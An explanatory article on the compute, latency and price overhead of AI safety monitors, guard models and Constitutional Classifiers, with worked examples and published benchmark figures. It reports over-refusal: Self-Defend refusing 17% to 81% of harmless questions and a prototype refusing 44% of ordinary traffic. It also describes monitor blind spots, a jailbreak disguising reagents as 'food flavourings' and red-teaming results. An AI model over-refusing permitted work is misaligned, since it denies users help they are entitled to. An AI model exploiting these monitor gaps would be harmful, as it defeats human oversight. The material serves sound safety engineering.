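# The compute cost of runtime safety classifiers and AI monitoring

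## What runtime monitors do and how their compute overhead is calculated

A runtime monitor is software, usually a machine-learning model itself, that checks a deployed AI model, called the guarded model, while people are using it. Developers run monitors to catch dangerous requests, harmful answers and, where an AI system can act on its own, unauthorised actions. The standard measure of how much computing power monitors need is the compute overhead, which is the compute used for monitoring divided by the compute used to run the guarded model.

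Published overheads differ widely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports 23.7% for a system at Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% for its successor. Estimates for checking an AI agent at every step reach about 20%. These figures are hard to compare because the 23.7% is a ratio of list prices, and the 1% is calculated relative to a different model from the one on which Anthropic tested the monitor.

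### Where each monitor acts

The simplest kind of monitor, an input classifier, scores the user's prompt and can block it before any reply appears. An output classifier scores the reply. The one that Sharma and colleagues trained rescores the reply after every small piece of text and cuts it off once a score is too high, but it can't take back text already on the user's screen. They tested it on about 10,000 outputs from jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), and in 1.17% of cases harmful text appeared before the cutoff.

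A classifier that checks only the prompt or only the reply can miss harmful content. For example, an attacker can tell the model to call chemical reagents "food flavourings", so that the reply by itself appears to be about food. An exchange classifier evaluates the reply together with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first scores the prompt alone, then keeps scoring the reply in the context of the prompt as the model generates it.

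A guard model is a separate language model used as a monitor to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. A guard model can serve as an input, output or exchange classifier, depending on which text the developer gives it.

An activation probe is a small classifier that runs on the guarded model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it generates each word. It does not require a second language model, and its score is ready at almost the same time as the word.

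Agents, meaning models that run commands, edit files or send messages, need a different checkpoint because the harm may come from an action rather than from text a user reads. An agent monitor looks at an action along with the record of the task so far. It can block the action if it runs beforehand, but can only raise an alarm if it runs afterwards.

Developers often chain monitors into a cascade, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one.

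### Thresholds and the two error rates

Most monitors give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Harmful traffic is rare, so the false positive rate has to be very small. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 harmless conversations, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. With a 1% false positive rate, it would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations.

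A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, since a monitor could detect every attack by flagging everything, without using any compute. Researchers therefore fix one rate and measure the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets the threshold so that a classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within several limits, including at most half a percentage point of extra false positives on WildChat's multi-turn conversations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues averaged detection over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced logarithmically to give enough weight to the low rates at which production systems have to operate. Developers give a monitor more compute to raise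 its detection rate at the same false positive rate.

The first stage of a cascade can have a much looser threshold because the second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. A false positive at the first stage uses extra compute and adds a short delay, but the user sees no refusal.

### Counting operations

A language model processes text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. For each token, the model makes a forward pass, in which it multiplies the numbers that represent the token by the model's parameters (also called weights), layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next token.

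A language model uses forward passes both to read a prompt and to generate a reply. It processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a step called prefill, but generates the reply one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. In both stages, it saves some intermediate results for every token in a "KV cache" so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* shows that the compute used by the model's main layers grows in proportion to the text's length with this cache, and with the square of the length without it.

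In one forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), where the estimate has a second term:

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\, n_{\text{layer}}\, n_{\text{ctx}}\, d_{\text{model}}$$

Here $n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the number of tokens in the context and $d_{\text{model}}$ the width of the model. The second term covers attention, the step that compares a token with the ones before it. In a standard design, N is about $12\, n_{\text{layer}}\, d_{\text{model}}^2$, so the attention term is $n_{\text{ctx}}/(12\, d_{\text{model}})$ times the basic 2N. For a large model of width 10,000, a context of 1,500 tokens adds about 1%, so the term can safely be dropped.

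At 120,000 tokens, a length that coding agents reach, attention doubles the large model's compute from the basic 2N. It adds proportionally more to a small monitor's compute because small models are narrower. A monitor of width 4,000 would need 3.5 times its basic 2N at that length, so an overhead of 8% by the simple rule would really be 14%.

N should count only active parameters, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a fraction of their weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model that has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. It therefore performs about 64 billion operations per token, plus those for attention.

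### The overhead formula and a worked example

Suppose the monitor has $N_m$ active parameters and processes $T_m$ tokens, while the guarded model has $N_g$ and processes $T_g$. Then

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{2N_m T_m}{2N_g T_g} = \frac{N_m}{N_g} \times \frac{T_m}{T_g}$$

A monitor's compute overhead is the ratio of its size to the guarded model's size, multiplied by the ratio of the tokens it processes to the tokens the guarded model processes. If the monitor is as big as the guarded model and processes the same text once, the overhead is 100%, which is why *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) warns that monitoring with a comparably capable model could double the cost.

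For example, a guarded model with 100 billion active parameters that reads a 1,000-token prompt and writes a 500-token reply performs 2 × 100 billion × 1,500 operations, or 300 trillion. A guard model with 8 billion parameters that reads all 1,500 tokens once performs 24 trillion, an overhead of 8%.

If the developer checks the prompt before the reply begins and the whole exchange when it ends, the guard processes 1,000 tokens and then 1,500. This takes 40 trillion operations and raises the overhead to 13%. If the guard keeps its own cached context from the first check, it needs to process only the 500 new tokens in the second, and the overhead returns to 8%. When the same guard monitors a 20-billion-parameter model, the overhead is 40% for a single reading of the exchange.

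Caching matters more as conversations get longer. Over ten turns of 1,500 tokens each, a guarded model with a cache processes 15,000 tokens. A guard that reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn processes 1,500 tokens, then 3,000, and so on up to 15,000, for a total of 82,500.

| Arrangement (8-billion guard) | Tokens through the guard | Tokens through the guarded model | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
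| Beside a 100-billion model, one reading | 1,500 | 1,500 | 8% |
| Prompt first, then the whole exchange from scratch | 2,500 | 1,500 | 13% |
| Prompt first, then only the reply, with a cache | 1,500 | 1,500 | 8% |
| Beside a 20-billion model, one reading | 1,500 | 1,500 | 40% |
| Ten turns beside a 100-billion model, rereading everything each turn | 82,500 | 15,000 | 44% |

The example leaves out the guard's instructions, which define what counts as unsafe. These can run to hundreds of tokens, but they are the same every time, so they can be cached. Sharma and colleagues assume in their estimate that they are.

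Monitoring compute is sometimes divided by a different quantity. A developer with a fixed budget may care about monitoring as a share of all compute, which is a smaller number. For example, an overhead of 25% is 20% of the total. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists its final system at 3.5%, but that is a percentage of the compute used by the previous generation of monitors, not by the guarded model.

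### What the operation count leaves out

Operations are a convenient unit because the count depends only on the models and the text. Developers incur overhead in other units, and the same monitor's overhead can look small in one unit and large in another.

Price is the closest alternative to counting operations. To calculate overhead this way, Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and multiplied the tokens each model would process by Anthropic's list prices. Output tokens are priced higher than input tokens, and a guard processes mostly input, so it adds proportionally less to the price than to the operations. Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token and prices are proportional to model size. The 8-billion-parameter guard in the example then adds 3.4% to the price, compared with 8%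 to the operations. With prompts as long as those on Claude.ai, the two measures are close (about 7% and 8%) because 97% of the tokens are input.

A monitor that uses less compute can still add more latency, the time a user waits. A separate classifier can read the prompt while the guarded model is reading it, so it need not delay the first word of the reply. Cunningham and colleagues, in their study of representation re-use, compare such classifiers with a kind of probe that appends a question to the prompt and has the guarded model process it. By their illustrative figures, the probe uses about 3% of the guarded model's operations and their largest separate classifier about 25%, but the probe may make the user wait longer. When monitoring replies, the separate classifier is slower because it lags by at least one forward pass, while a probe produces its score during generation.

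A monitor also occupies memory, even when idle. Eight billion parameters at two bytes each fill 16 gigabytes of an accelerator (the specialised chip that runs the model), space that could otherwise hold cached contexts for other users. How To Scale Your Model calculates that one 8,192-token conversation takes 6.7 gigabytes of cache on the older Llama 2 13B, or 1.3 gigabytes if the design shares cached data among parts of the attention step. The guard's weights therefore displace roughly 2 to 12 such conversations, and serving fewer users at once raises the cost of each token.

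### Why generated tokens take more accelerator time

Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* splits the time of a forward pass into arithmetic, moving data in and out of memory, moving data between chips, and fixed delays. The operation count covers only the arithmetic, so it is a fair approximation of the time needed to read a prompt but often a bad one for generation.

A chip must fetch a model's weights from memory before it can multiply by them. When the model reads a 1,000-token prompt, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it on all 1,000 tokens. When the model generates a reply for a single user, the chip fetches every weight again for each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts generation at one or two operations per byte fetched. Google's TPU v5e, the chip analysed in *How To Scale Your Model*, can perform about 240 operations in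 the time it takes to fetch a byte, so nearly all of its arithmetic capacity is idle when it generates for one user. Generating replies for many users at once lets a single fetch of the weights serve them all. It takes around 240 simultaneous replies to keep the TPU v5e's arithmetic units busy, and each reply has its own cached context, which other users' requests cannot share. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that, for the Qwen3 model, generation moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prompt reading does.

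Epoch AI calculated how long Kimi K2.6 takes on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips to process requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. With 100 simultaneous users and no allowance for real-world inefficiency, reading the input takes about 100 milliseconds and generating the output about 918. A generated token therefore takes about 70 times as long as an input token, though the two need a similar number of operations. With 869 users, enough to keep the rack's arithmetic units fully busy, a generated token still takes 12 times as long.

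These ratios change a guard's overhead. If a generated token takes 12 times as long as a prompt token, the guarded model in the worked example takes as long as it would to process 7,000 prompt tokens. The guard processes its 1,500 tokens in one pass, at 8% of the guarded model's time per prompt token, so its overhead in accelerator time is 1.7%.

That low figure depends on the guard seeing all the text at once. If the guard has to score each token as it appears, it fetches its weights again for each token, as the guarded model does, and its time overhead rises back towards the ratio of the bytes that the two models fetch. The overhead falls between these two cases if the guard receives the reply in batches of tokens, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Sharma and colleagues assumed for simplicity that their classifiers saw whole replies, so the 23.7% excludes any overhead that streaming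 adds.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, ran ordinary chat prompts through small open models with various defences attached. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding Llama Guard raised the average input from 67 tokens to 789 and more than doubled the total tokens processed, but barely changed latency (12.4 against 12.5). SmoothLLM, a defence that has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt, raised the average output from 504 tokens to 3,016. Latency rose sixfold to 75.2, and energy use also rose about sixfold. The tests ran on a single server, and the researchers treat the absolute numbers as relative comparisons only.

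For mixture-of-experts models, operation counts are an even less reliable guide to running time. Epoch AI points out in a comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models that the amount of data a model must fetch per generated token depends on its total parameters, because serving a large group of users requires nearly all the experts. The 8-billion-parameter guard adds 25% overhead to Kimi K2.6 when measured by active parameters, but its weights are less than 1% of Kimi's trillion total parameters.

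### Idle chips, partial coverage and a bigger guarded model

A guard that runs on arithmetic units left idle by generation still has an overhead of 8% by the definition, because the operations still take place. Whether it displaces other work depends on what else the chips would have done. Serving systems already fill such gaps with other users' prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. In Epoch AI's example, there is no spare arithmetic above 869 users, or above 130 users with 25,000-token prompts. Epoch AI also estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to serve them about 3.4-fold, so spare capacity should find other buyers. Monitoring displaces the least work when it can wait until demand is low, but by then it is too late to block anything.

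Checking only part of the traffic reduces the overhead proportionally. A guard with 8% overhead that checks 5% of traffic adds 0.4% overall, provided the checked conversations are of ordinary length. In their re-use study, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the overhead of a cascade as that of the first stage plus *f* times that of the second, where *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. They leave out harmful traffic because there is so little of it. If the first stage is a probe with 0.1% overhead, the second is the 8% guard, and *f* is 5.5% (the escalation rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*), the total is 0.54%.

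The share of harmful conversations caught at such a low overhead depends on how the system picks the 5% it checks. A guard with a 90% detection rate that checks a random 5% of conversations catches 4.5% of the harmful ones. If a first stage selects the 5% and passes on nearly every harmful conversation, the same guard catches almost 90% of them with the same compute. Reports that give an overhead for partial coverage should therefore also give the detection rate over all traffic.

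The overhead percentage can also fall without any change to the monitor. The 8-billion-parameter guard performs the same 24 trillion operations on the same exchange whichever model it monitors, but this adds 40% to the compute of a 20-billion-parameter model, 8% for a 100-billion model and 2% for a 400-billion model. Longer outputs have a similar effect. If the 100-billion model generates 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before its 500-token reply, and the guard doesn't check the reasoning, the overhead drops from 8% to 1.8%. Monitoring still takes the same amount of compute, but it covers a smaller share of the model's output.

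Anthropic's 1% overhead figure depends heavily on which model's compute is the denominator. The company ran its trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but states the overhead as it would be for Claude Opus 4.0, a model from its more expensive tier. The same monitor's overhead would be a higher percentage for Sonnet. A fair comparison of two monitors uses the same guarded model and traffic for both, or gives each monitor's operations per exchange alongside the ratio.

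## Guard models that read prompts and replies

A guard model reads its instructions and the conversation, then gives a verdict, usually in a few words. Reading normally takes more operations than writing, but writing often takes longer. A guard that writes its reasoning before the verdict can therefore take ten or more times as long as one of the same size that doesn't.

### The template, the policy and the label

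Each guard takes its input in a fixed layout, called a template. Qwen3Guard, a family of open guards from Qwen (2025), uses a template with a task description, a safety policy, a list of categories such as violence and copyright violation, the conversation, and the required answer format. The guard then writes a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category. When it checks a reply, it also writes a line on whether the assistant refused the request.

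A longer policy gives the guard more text to process on every call, unless the server has cached the fixed part of the template. Developers can keep the policy short by training the rules into the guard. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard whose policy is one paragraph defining safe and unsafe replies, plus a list of 27 categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which the developer supplies a policy with every call and can change the rules without retraining the guard.

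*BabelSafe* (2026) tests how much the policy text helps. The researchers ran their guard, BabelGuard-7B, with and without the relevant rules in its template and scored it by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct (1 is perfect). Adding the rules raised F1 from 0.95 to 0.97 on simple prompts and from 0.54 to 0.66 on replies. The gain was largest for rules that the researchers had left out of training, where average F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

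A guard model's answer can be a single word or several paragraphs. BabelGuard-1.5B writes only "safe" or "unsafe" and takes 0.055 seconds per case. BabelGuard-7B, which is less than five times as large, writes four lines, including a rationale of up to three sentences, and takes 1.46 seconds, or 27 times as long.

### Why the length of the answer matters

Like any language model, a guard takes much longer to write a token than to read one. *HARISSA* (2026) gives timings for small models handling one request at a time on an Nvidia A40. An 8-billion-parameter model took 87 milliseconds to read a medical exam question and 28 milliseconds to write each token. At those speeds, writing a three-token label takes about as long as reading the question, and writing a 285-token explanation takes eight seconds.

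Batching requests reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) timed twelve guards, giving each one all the benchmark prompts in a single batch. Four of the guards are versions of Llama 3.1 8B that write between 18 and 194 tokens. They took roughly 2.6 milliseconds per prompt, plus 0.12 milliseconds for each token written, so writing 22 tokens takes them about as long as everything else they do. Model size also matters. ShieldGemma 27B was the slowest of the twelve, at 53 milliseconds, even though it writes only one token.

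### Tokens, latency, energy and price

In the July 2026 comparison of eleven defences by Zhang and colleagues, Llama Guard had as little effect on the latency of other models as on that of Llama-3.1-8B. Across the five models for which they report its costs, it multiplied input tokens by 12 to 19, but latency changed by only −1% to +2% and energy use by −2% to +4%. A guard can't save energy, so differences this small are probably noise.

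The HARISSA timings also suggest a small effect. Reading Llama Guard's extra tokens and writing a short label should add around 0.2 seconds to Llama-3.1-8B's 12.5 seconds, or less than 2%. Zhang and colleagues give no unit for latency, but seconds fit the speed of their hardware.

However, Llama Guard more than doubles the number of operations if it is about as large as the guarded model. Its effect on price is somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues rate price only qualitatively, and they group Llama Guard with SmoothLLM, which generates several replies, as the two defences with the largest overhead. The two hardly belong in the same group. If Llama Guard and the guarded model have the same token prices, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, Llama Guard adds about 27% to the bill for Llama-3.1-8B, while SmoothLLM multiplies it by six.

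The defences that added more latency weren't more effective. Zhang and colleagues sent each model a set of plainly unsafe questions. Llama Guard reduced the share that the model answered by at most four percentage points, and on two of the six models the share rose by about two points, which again suggests noise. Self-Defend, in which the model examines the request before answering, reduced the share to 2% or less on five models and added at most 12% to latency. But it also refused 17% to 81% of the harmless questions in the same collection.

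### Direct, written and hidden reasoning

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard output a label immediately. GuardReasoner, an open guard from 2025, first writes a rationale of about 270 tokens. CoLaGuard and RealGuard, both from 2026, reason without writing out the steps.

A language model normally turns its final internal state into a token, then takes that token as its next input. CoLaGuard and RealGuard skip the token and use the internal state as the next input, though CoLaGuard adjusts it first. Each of these hidden steps takes about as many operations as writing a token, so the guards save compute by taking six steps or fewer instead of writing 270 tokens. Developers first train such a guard to write rationales, then replace the written steps with hidden ones in stages.

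Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, gave CoLaGuard a fixed six steps. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, made the number variable: their guard stops when it puts the probability that its reasoning is complete above 70%. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 1.6 steps. They also timed the main kinds of guard on one setup, in batches of eight:

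| Guard | Reasoning | Tokens written | Latency (ms) | F1 on prompts (%) | F1 on replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | None | 3.1 | 29 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | None | 3.4 | 62 | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | None | 12.4 | 33 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | None | 12.5 | 64 | 83.7 | 79.1 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Written | 285 | 792 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| CoLaGuard 8B | Hidden, 6 steps | 12.7 | 59 | 79.4 | 81.7 |
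| RealGuard 8B | Hidden, 1.6 steps | 14.7 | 57 | 82.8 | 81.6 |

RealGuard was 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate. Qwen3Guard 0.6B was slower than Llama Guard 3, which has 13 times as many parameters but writes a quarter as many tokens. Llama Guard 4 was slower and slightly less accurate than Llama Guard 3.

Most of CoLaGuard's advantage over Llama Guard 3 comes from its training. When Sai and colleagues cut its hidden reasoning steps from six to none, latency fell from 342 to 236 milliseconds and average F1 fell from 83.8% to 80.9%. Llama Guard 3 scored 75.6% in the same tests, so CoLaGuard kept about two-thirds of its lead without them. The test may overstate what the steps contribute, because CoLaGuard was trained with six. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a version of their 8-billion-parameter guard, RealGuard, to give labels directly. That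 version averaged 2.1 points lower than RealGuard over three tasks. It also took 68 milliseconds, compared with RealGuard's 57, even though it had no hidden steps to run, so differences of ten milliseconds mean little on this setup.

A setting that uses no compute can matter more than reasoning does. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label lets the developer choose whether to block borderline cases. The table shows scores for the loose setting, which lets them through. The strict setting, which blocks them, lowers the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 on prompts from 83.7% to 76.5% but raises its F1 on replies from 79.1% to 81.3%. F1 also depends on how much of the test set is harmful, so these scores don't show how a guard would perform at the 0.1% false positive rate needed for real traffic.

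Written reasoning doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Paved with True Intents*, an 8-billion-parameter guard trained to reason reached an F1 of 0.836 on prompts and took 25 milliseconds per prompt. Another version of the same model, which wrote only a one-sentence summary of the user's intent and a label, scored 0.812 in 5.5 milliseconds. GuardReasoner scored 0.804 in 32 milliseconds.

Written reasoning leaves a record that people can check. Liu and colleagues trained a separate 1-billion-parameter model to provide this record for RealGuard, and it writes explanations on request in about 245 milliseconds. An automated judge found 88% of the explanations for the 8-billion-parameter guard acceptable, though the model can still write a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict. Other guards write the label first and the explanation afterwards. The system in *Protect* (2025) blocks or passes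 a request as soon as the label is complete, while it is still writing the explanation. The explanation then doesn't delay the decision, but it still takes compute to write and can't improve a verdict that has already been given.

### A long policy attached to a short message

A guard model that reads a custom policy can spend nearly all its operations on the policy. Suppose a user sends a 50-token message, and a guarded model with 100 billion parameters writes a 200-token reply. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model checks the message against a 2,000-token policy and writes 137 tokens, the average that *Paved with True Intents* reports for the larger version. The smaller model uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token, according to Microsoft Foundry's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page. Its check takes about 16 trillion operations, which adds 31% to the guarded model's 50 trillion.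 If the server has cached the policy, the overhead falls to 2.7%.

Reading the policy also accounts for most of the price. OpenRouter's listing *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* gives $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. At those rates, a million such checks cost about $195, of which $150 is for reading the policy, $41 for the guard's output and $4 for reading the messages.

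Caching requires a template that puts the policy before the message, as BabelGuard's does. It works less well for a service whose customers each have their own policy, because every cached policy takes up memory. Caching also reduces running time much less than it reduces operations, because the guard still has to generate its 137 tokens.

Putting several policies into one call also saves compute, because the guard reads the message only once. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested this and counted an answer as correct only if the guard classified the input correctly under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so on 46.3% of inputs and the smaller on 43.6%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform a guard that reasons from the policy.

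### Holding back a streamed reply

Chat services usually show a reply as the model writes it, but a guard that classifies whole replies can't check one until it is finished. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* describes two ways its Guardrails product handles this. On one interface, Guardrails holds back the reply until it has checked all of it, so the user loses streaming. On the other, it lets the reply stream and only logs the verdict, so it can't block anything.

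Checking after every sentence is a compromise. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each sentence in a buffer until a 4-billion-parameter guard approves it, while the guarded model writes the next one. The user waits for the first sentence, but later checks add no delay as long as the guard keeps up. The guard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences.

These repeated checks can add a lot of compute. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply of 20 sentences, a guard that rereads the prompt and the reply so far after every sentence processes 25,250 tokens instead of 1,500. For the 8-billion-parameter guard beside the 100-billion-parameter model, the overhead rises from 8% to 135%. If the guard caches what it has already read, the overhead stays close to 8%, plus a little for writing 20 labels.

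Each check also adds a chance of flagging something harmless. Yu and colleagues report that their guard flagged 7.4% of safe replies at some point, far more than a production service could block. On their own benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of safe replies at some point, although its F1 was 95% when it judged only complete replies.

To check every token, developers replace the written label with a small output layer that turns the guard's internal state into a score. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard both work this way. One pass over the reply scores every token, whereas writing a label for each token would multiply the compute by the length of the label. Checking each token as it appears still adds time. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that a monitor that works on the guarded model's own internal states adds 2.3 milliseconds per token,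 or about 2.4 seconds over a 1,024-token reply.

### Research timings and production timings

Published latencies for the same guard differ by a factor of more than 100, mainly because researchers run it in different ways. All times in this table are in milliseconds per check:

| Guard | Cloudflare, in production | *BabelSafe*, one A100 | Sai and colleagues, one H100 | Liu and colleagues, batches of 8 | *Paved with True Intents*, one large batch |
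|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | about 500 | 111 | 111 | 29 | – |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | – | 279 | – | 62 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | – | 330 | – | 64 | – |
| GuardReasoner 8B | – | – | 4,408 | 792 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | – | 13,263 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | – | – | – | – | 25 |

GuardReasoner generated between 285 and 290 tokens in all three tests, so answer length doesn't explain the gap between 4.4 seconds and 32 milliseconds. The low figure is almost certainly the whole run's duration divided by the number of prompts, which is a reasonable measure of the accelerator time each check uses but not of how long a user would wait. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard looks more than 500 times as fast as the smaller one for a similar reason. *BabelSafe* used the transformers library, a general research tool, while *Paved with True Intents* used vLLM, which is designed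 to serve many requests at once.

Mixing the two kinds of figure gives misleading comparisons. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) lists 8 to 15 milliseconds for its own very small guards, timed one input at a time, alongside 26 to 36 milliseconds that it quotes for GuardReasoner. Both sets of timings come from an H100, but GuardReasoner could hardly write 285 tokens in 36 milliseconds without batching, so its figures are probably averages over a batch. The difference would be much larger for a user waiting for a single verdict.

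Even the relative slowdown from reasoning depends on the setup. GuardReasoner took 40 times as long as Llama Guard 3 in Sai and colleagues' test and 27 times as long in Liu and colleagues'. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guard that generates arguments for both a safe and an unsafe reading before deciding. It took ten times as long as a version without reasoning (0.664 seconds against 0.067). In the large batch, GuardReasoner took only seven times as long as the fastest guard of its size.

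Cloudflare's figure of about 500 milliseconds is the only production latency in the table. It is the typical delay the guard adds to a request. Cloudflare doesn't say how much of this delay is computation, and network travel, waiting for a free chip and separate checks of the prompt and the reply could all contribute. Cloudflare also splits long texts into chunks and sends each to the guard separately, which adds more delay.

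OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, works like gpt-oss-safeguard. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. If the rest went to running the guarded models, the overhead was up to 19%. OpenAI uses the most compute when a model is new and its policies are strictest, and it limits compute use by having small classifiers choose what the tool reviews in areas such as biology and self-harm. In some cases the tool runs in the background so the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can still step in if the tool finds something unsafe.

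## Constitutional Classifiers and the fall from 23.7% to about 1% overhead

Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written set of rules, so they don't have to read a long policy on every call. The 2025 version added 23.7% to the price of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. The 2026 version uses 3.5% as much compute as its predecessor. Most of the saving comes from running a large classifier on only about one exchange in eighteen.

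### Training on written rules

The rules, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, list harmful and harmless kinds of content. Their example for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic makes more examples by translating and rephrasing these and by putting them into known jailbreak formats. A model also writes new attack prompts, and contractors supply ordinary harmless text.

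To change what the classifiers block, developers rewrite the constitution, generate new training data and retrain. The overhead figures exclude the compute this takes because it doesn't grow with traffic.

The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and writes a single token as its verdict. The output classifier reads only the reply. Instead of writing a verdict, it has an extra output layer that estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Its training minimises this loss:

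$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is the reply, and $y$ is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The sum penalises the classifier at each position $T'$ for the gap between $y$ and its estimate of $y$ from the first $T'$ tokens. The first term is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ, and it keeps the classifier close to the language model it started as.

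At the start of training, the estimate is the score at the current token. It gradually shifts to the highest score so far, which it reaches three-quarters of the way through training. The highest score matches how the classifier works in use, because the first score above the threshold ends the reply. Sharma and colleagues didn't train on the highest score from the start because only one token in each reply would then affect the classifier's weights, which can make training unstable.

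### How Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7%

The 23.7% overhead is a ratio of list prices. It applies to two classifiers, trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, that guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the sample of Claude.ai traffic that Sharma and colleagues used, the average prompt has N = 19,323 tokens and the average reply has M = 607. The input classifier reads N tokens and writes one. The output classifier reads M tokens and writes none. At Anthropic's list prices, an output token cost five times as much as an input token for both models. If a Haiku token costs a fraction *p* of a Sonnet token, then

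$$\text{overhead} = p \times \frac{N + M + 5}{N + 5M} \approx 0.89\,p$$

Haiku cost $0.80 per million input tokens and Sonnet $3, so the price ratio *p* is 0.27. The overhead is then 23.8%, which matches the published 23.7% apart from rounding. For a million average exchanges, Sonnet would cost about $67,000 and the classifiers about $16,000.

Together, the two classifiers read the same text that Sonnet processes, so if prices are proportional to model size, they add the full 27% to the number of operations. The price overhead also depends on the traffic. With the 1,000-token prompt and 500-token reply from the earlier example, the same classifiers would add only 11% to the price, because expensive output tokens make up more of Sonnet's bill.

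Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, prompted to do the same job. Their method gives these overheads for an average exchange:

| Pair of classifiers | Tokens read | Tokens written | Overhead by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet with instructions only | 19,930 | 2 | 89% |
| Sonnet with 32 worked examples | 19,930 | 2 | 89% |
| Sonnet with written reasoning | 19,930 | 483 | 100% |
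| Haiku, trained from the constitution | 19,930 | 1 | 23.7% |

The 32 examples add nothing because the method treats them as cached. Nearly all the saving comes from using the smaller model.

The input classifier accounts for 97% of the Haiku pair's compute because prompts are much longer than replies. With only its own safety training, Claude gave harmful answers to 14% of a sample of prompts from red-teaming, in which people were paid to try to break the safeguards. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the remaining attacks while reading 3% of the tokens. These tests don't show how many attacks it would stop by itself.

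### The red-teamed prototype was a costlier system

The 2025 paper's main red-teaming result comes from a prototype, not the 23.7% system. The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers trained from the same model. 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking it and submitted 113 reports. No participant got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But two classifiers of Sonnet's size would add about 89% to the price, and the prototype refused 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

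Sharma and colleagues used automated tests for the Haiku version, and the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demo that, like the Haiku version, covered chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a domain.

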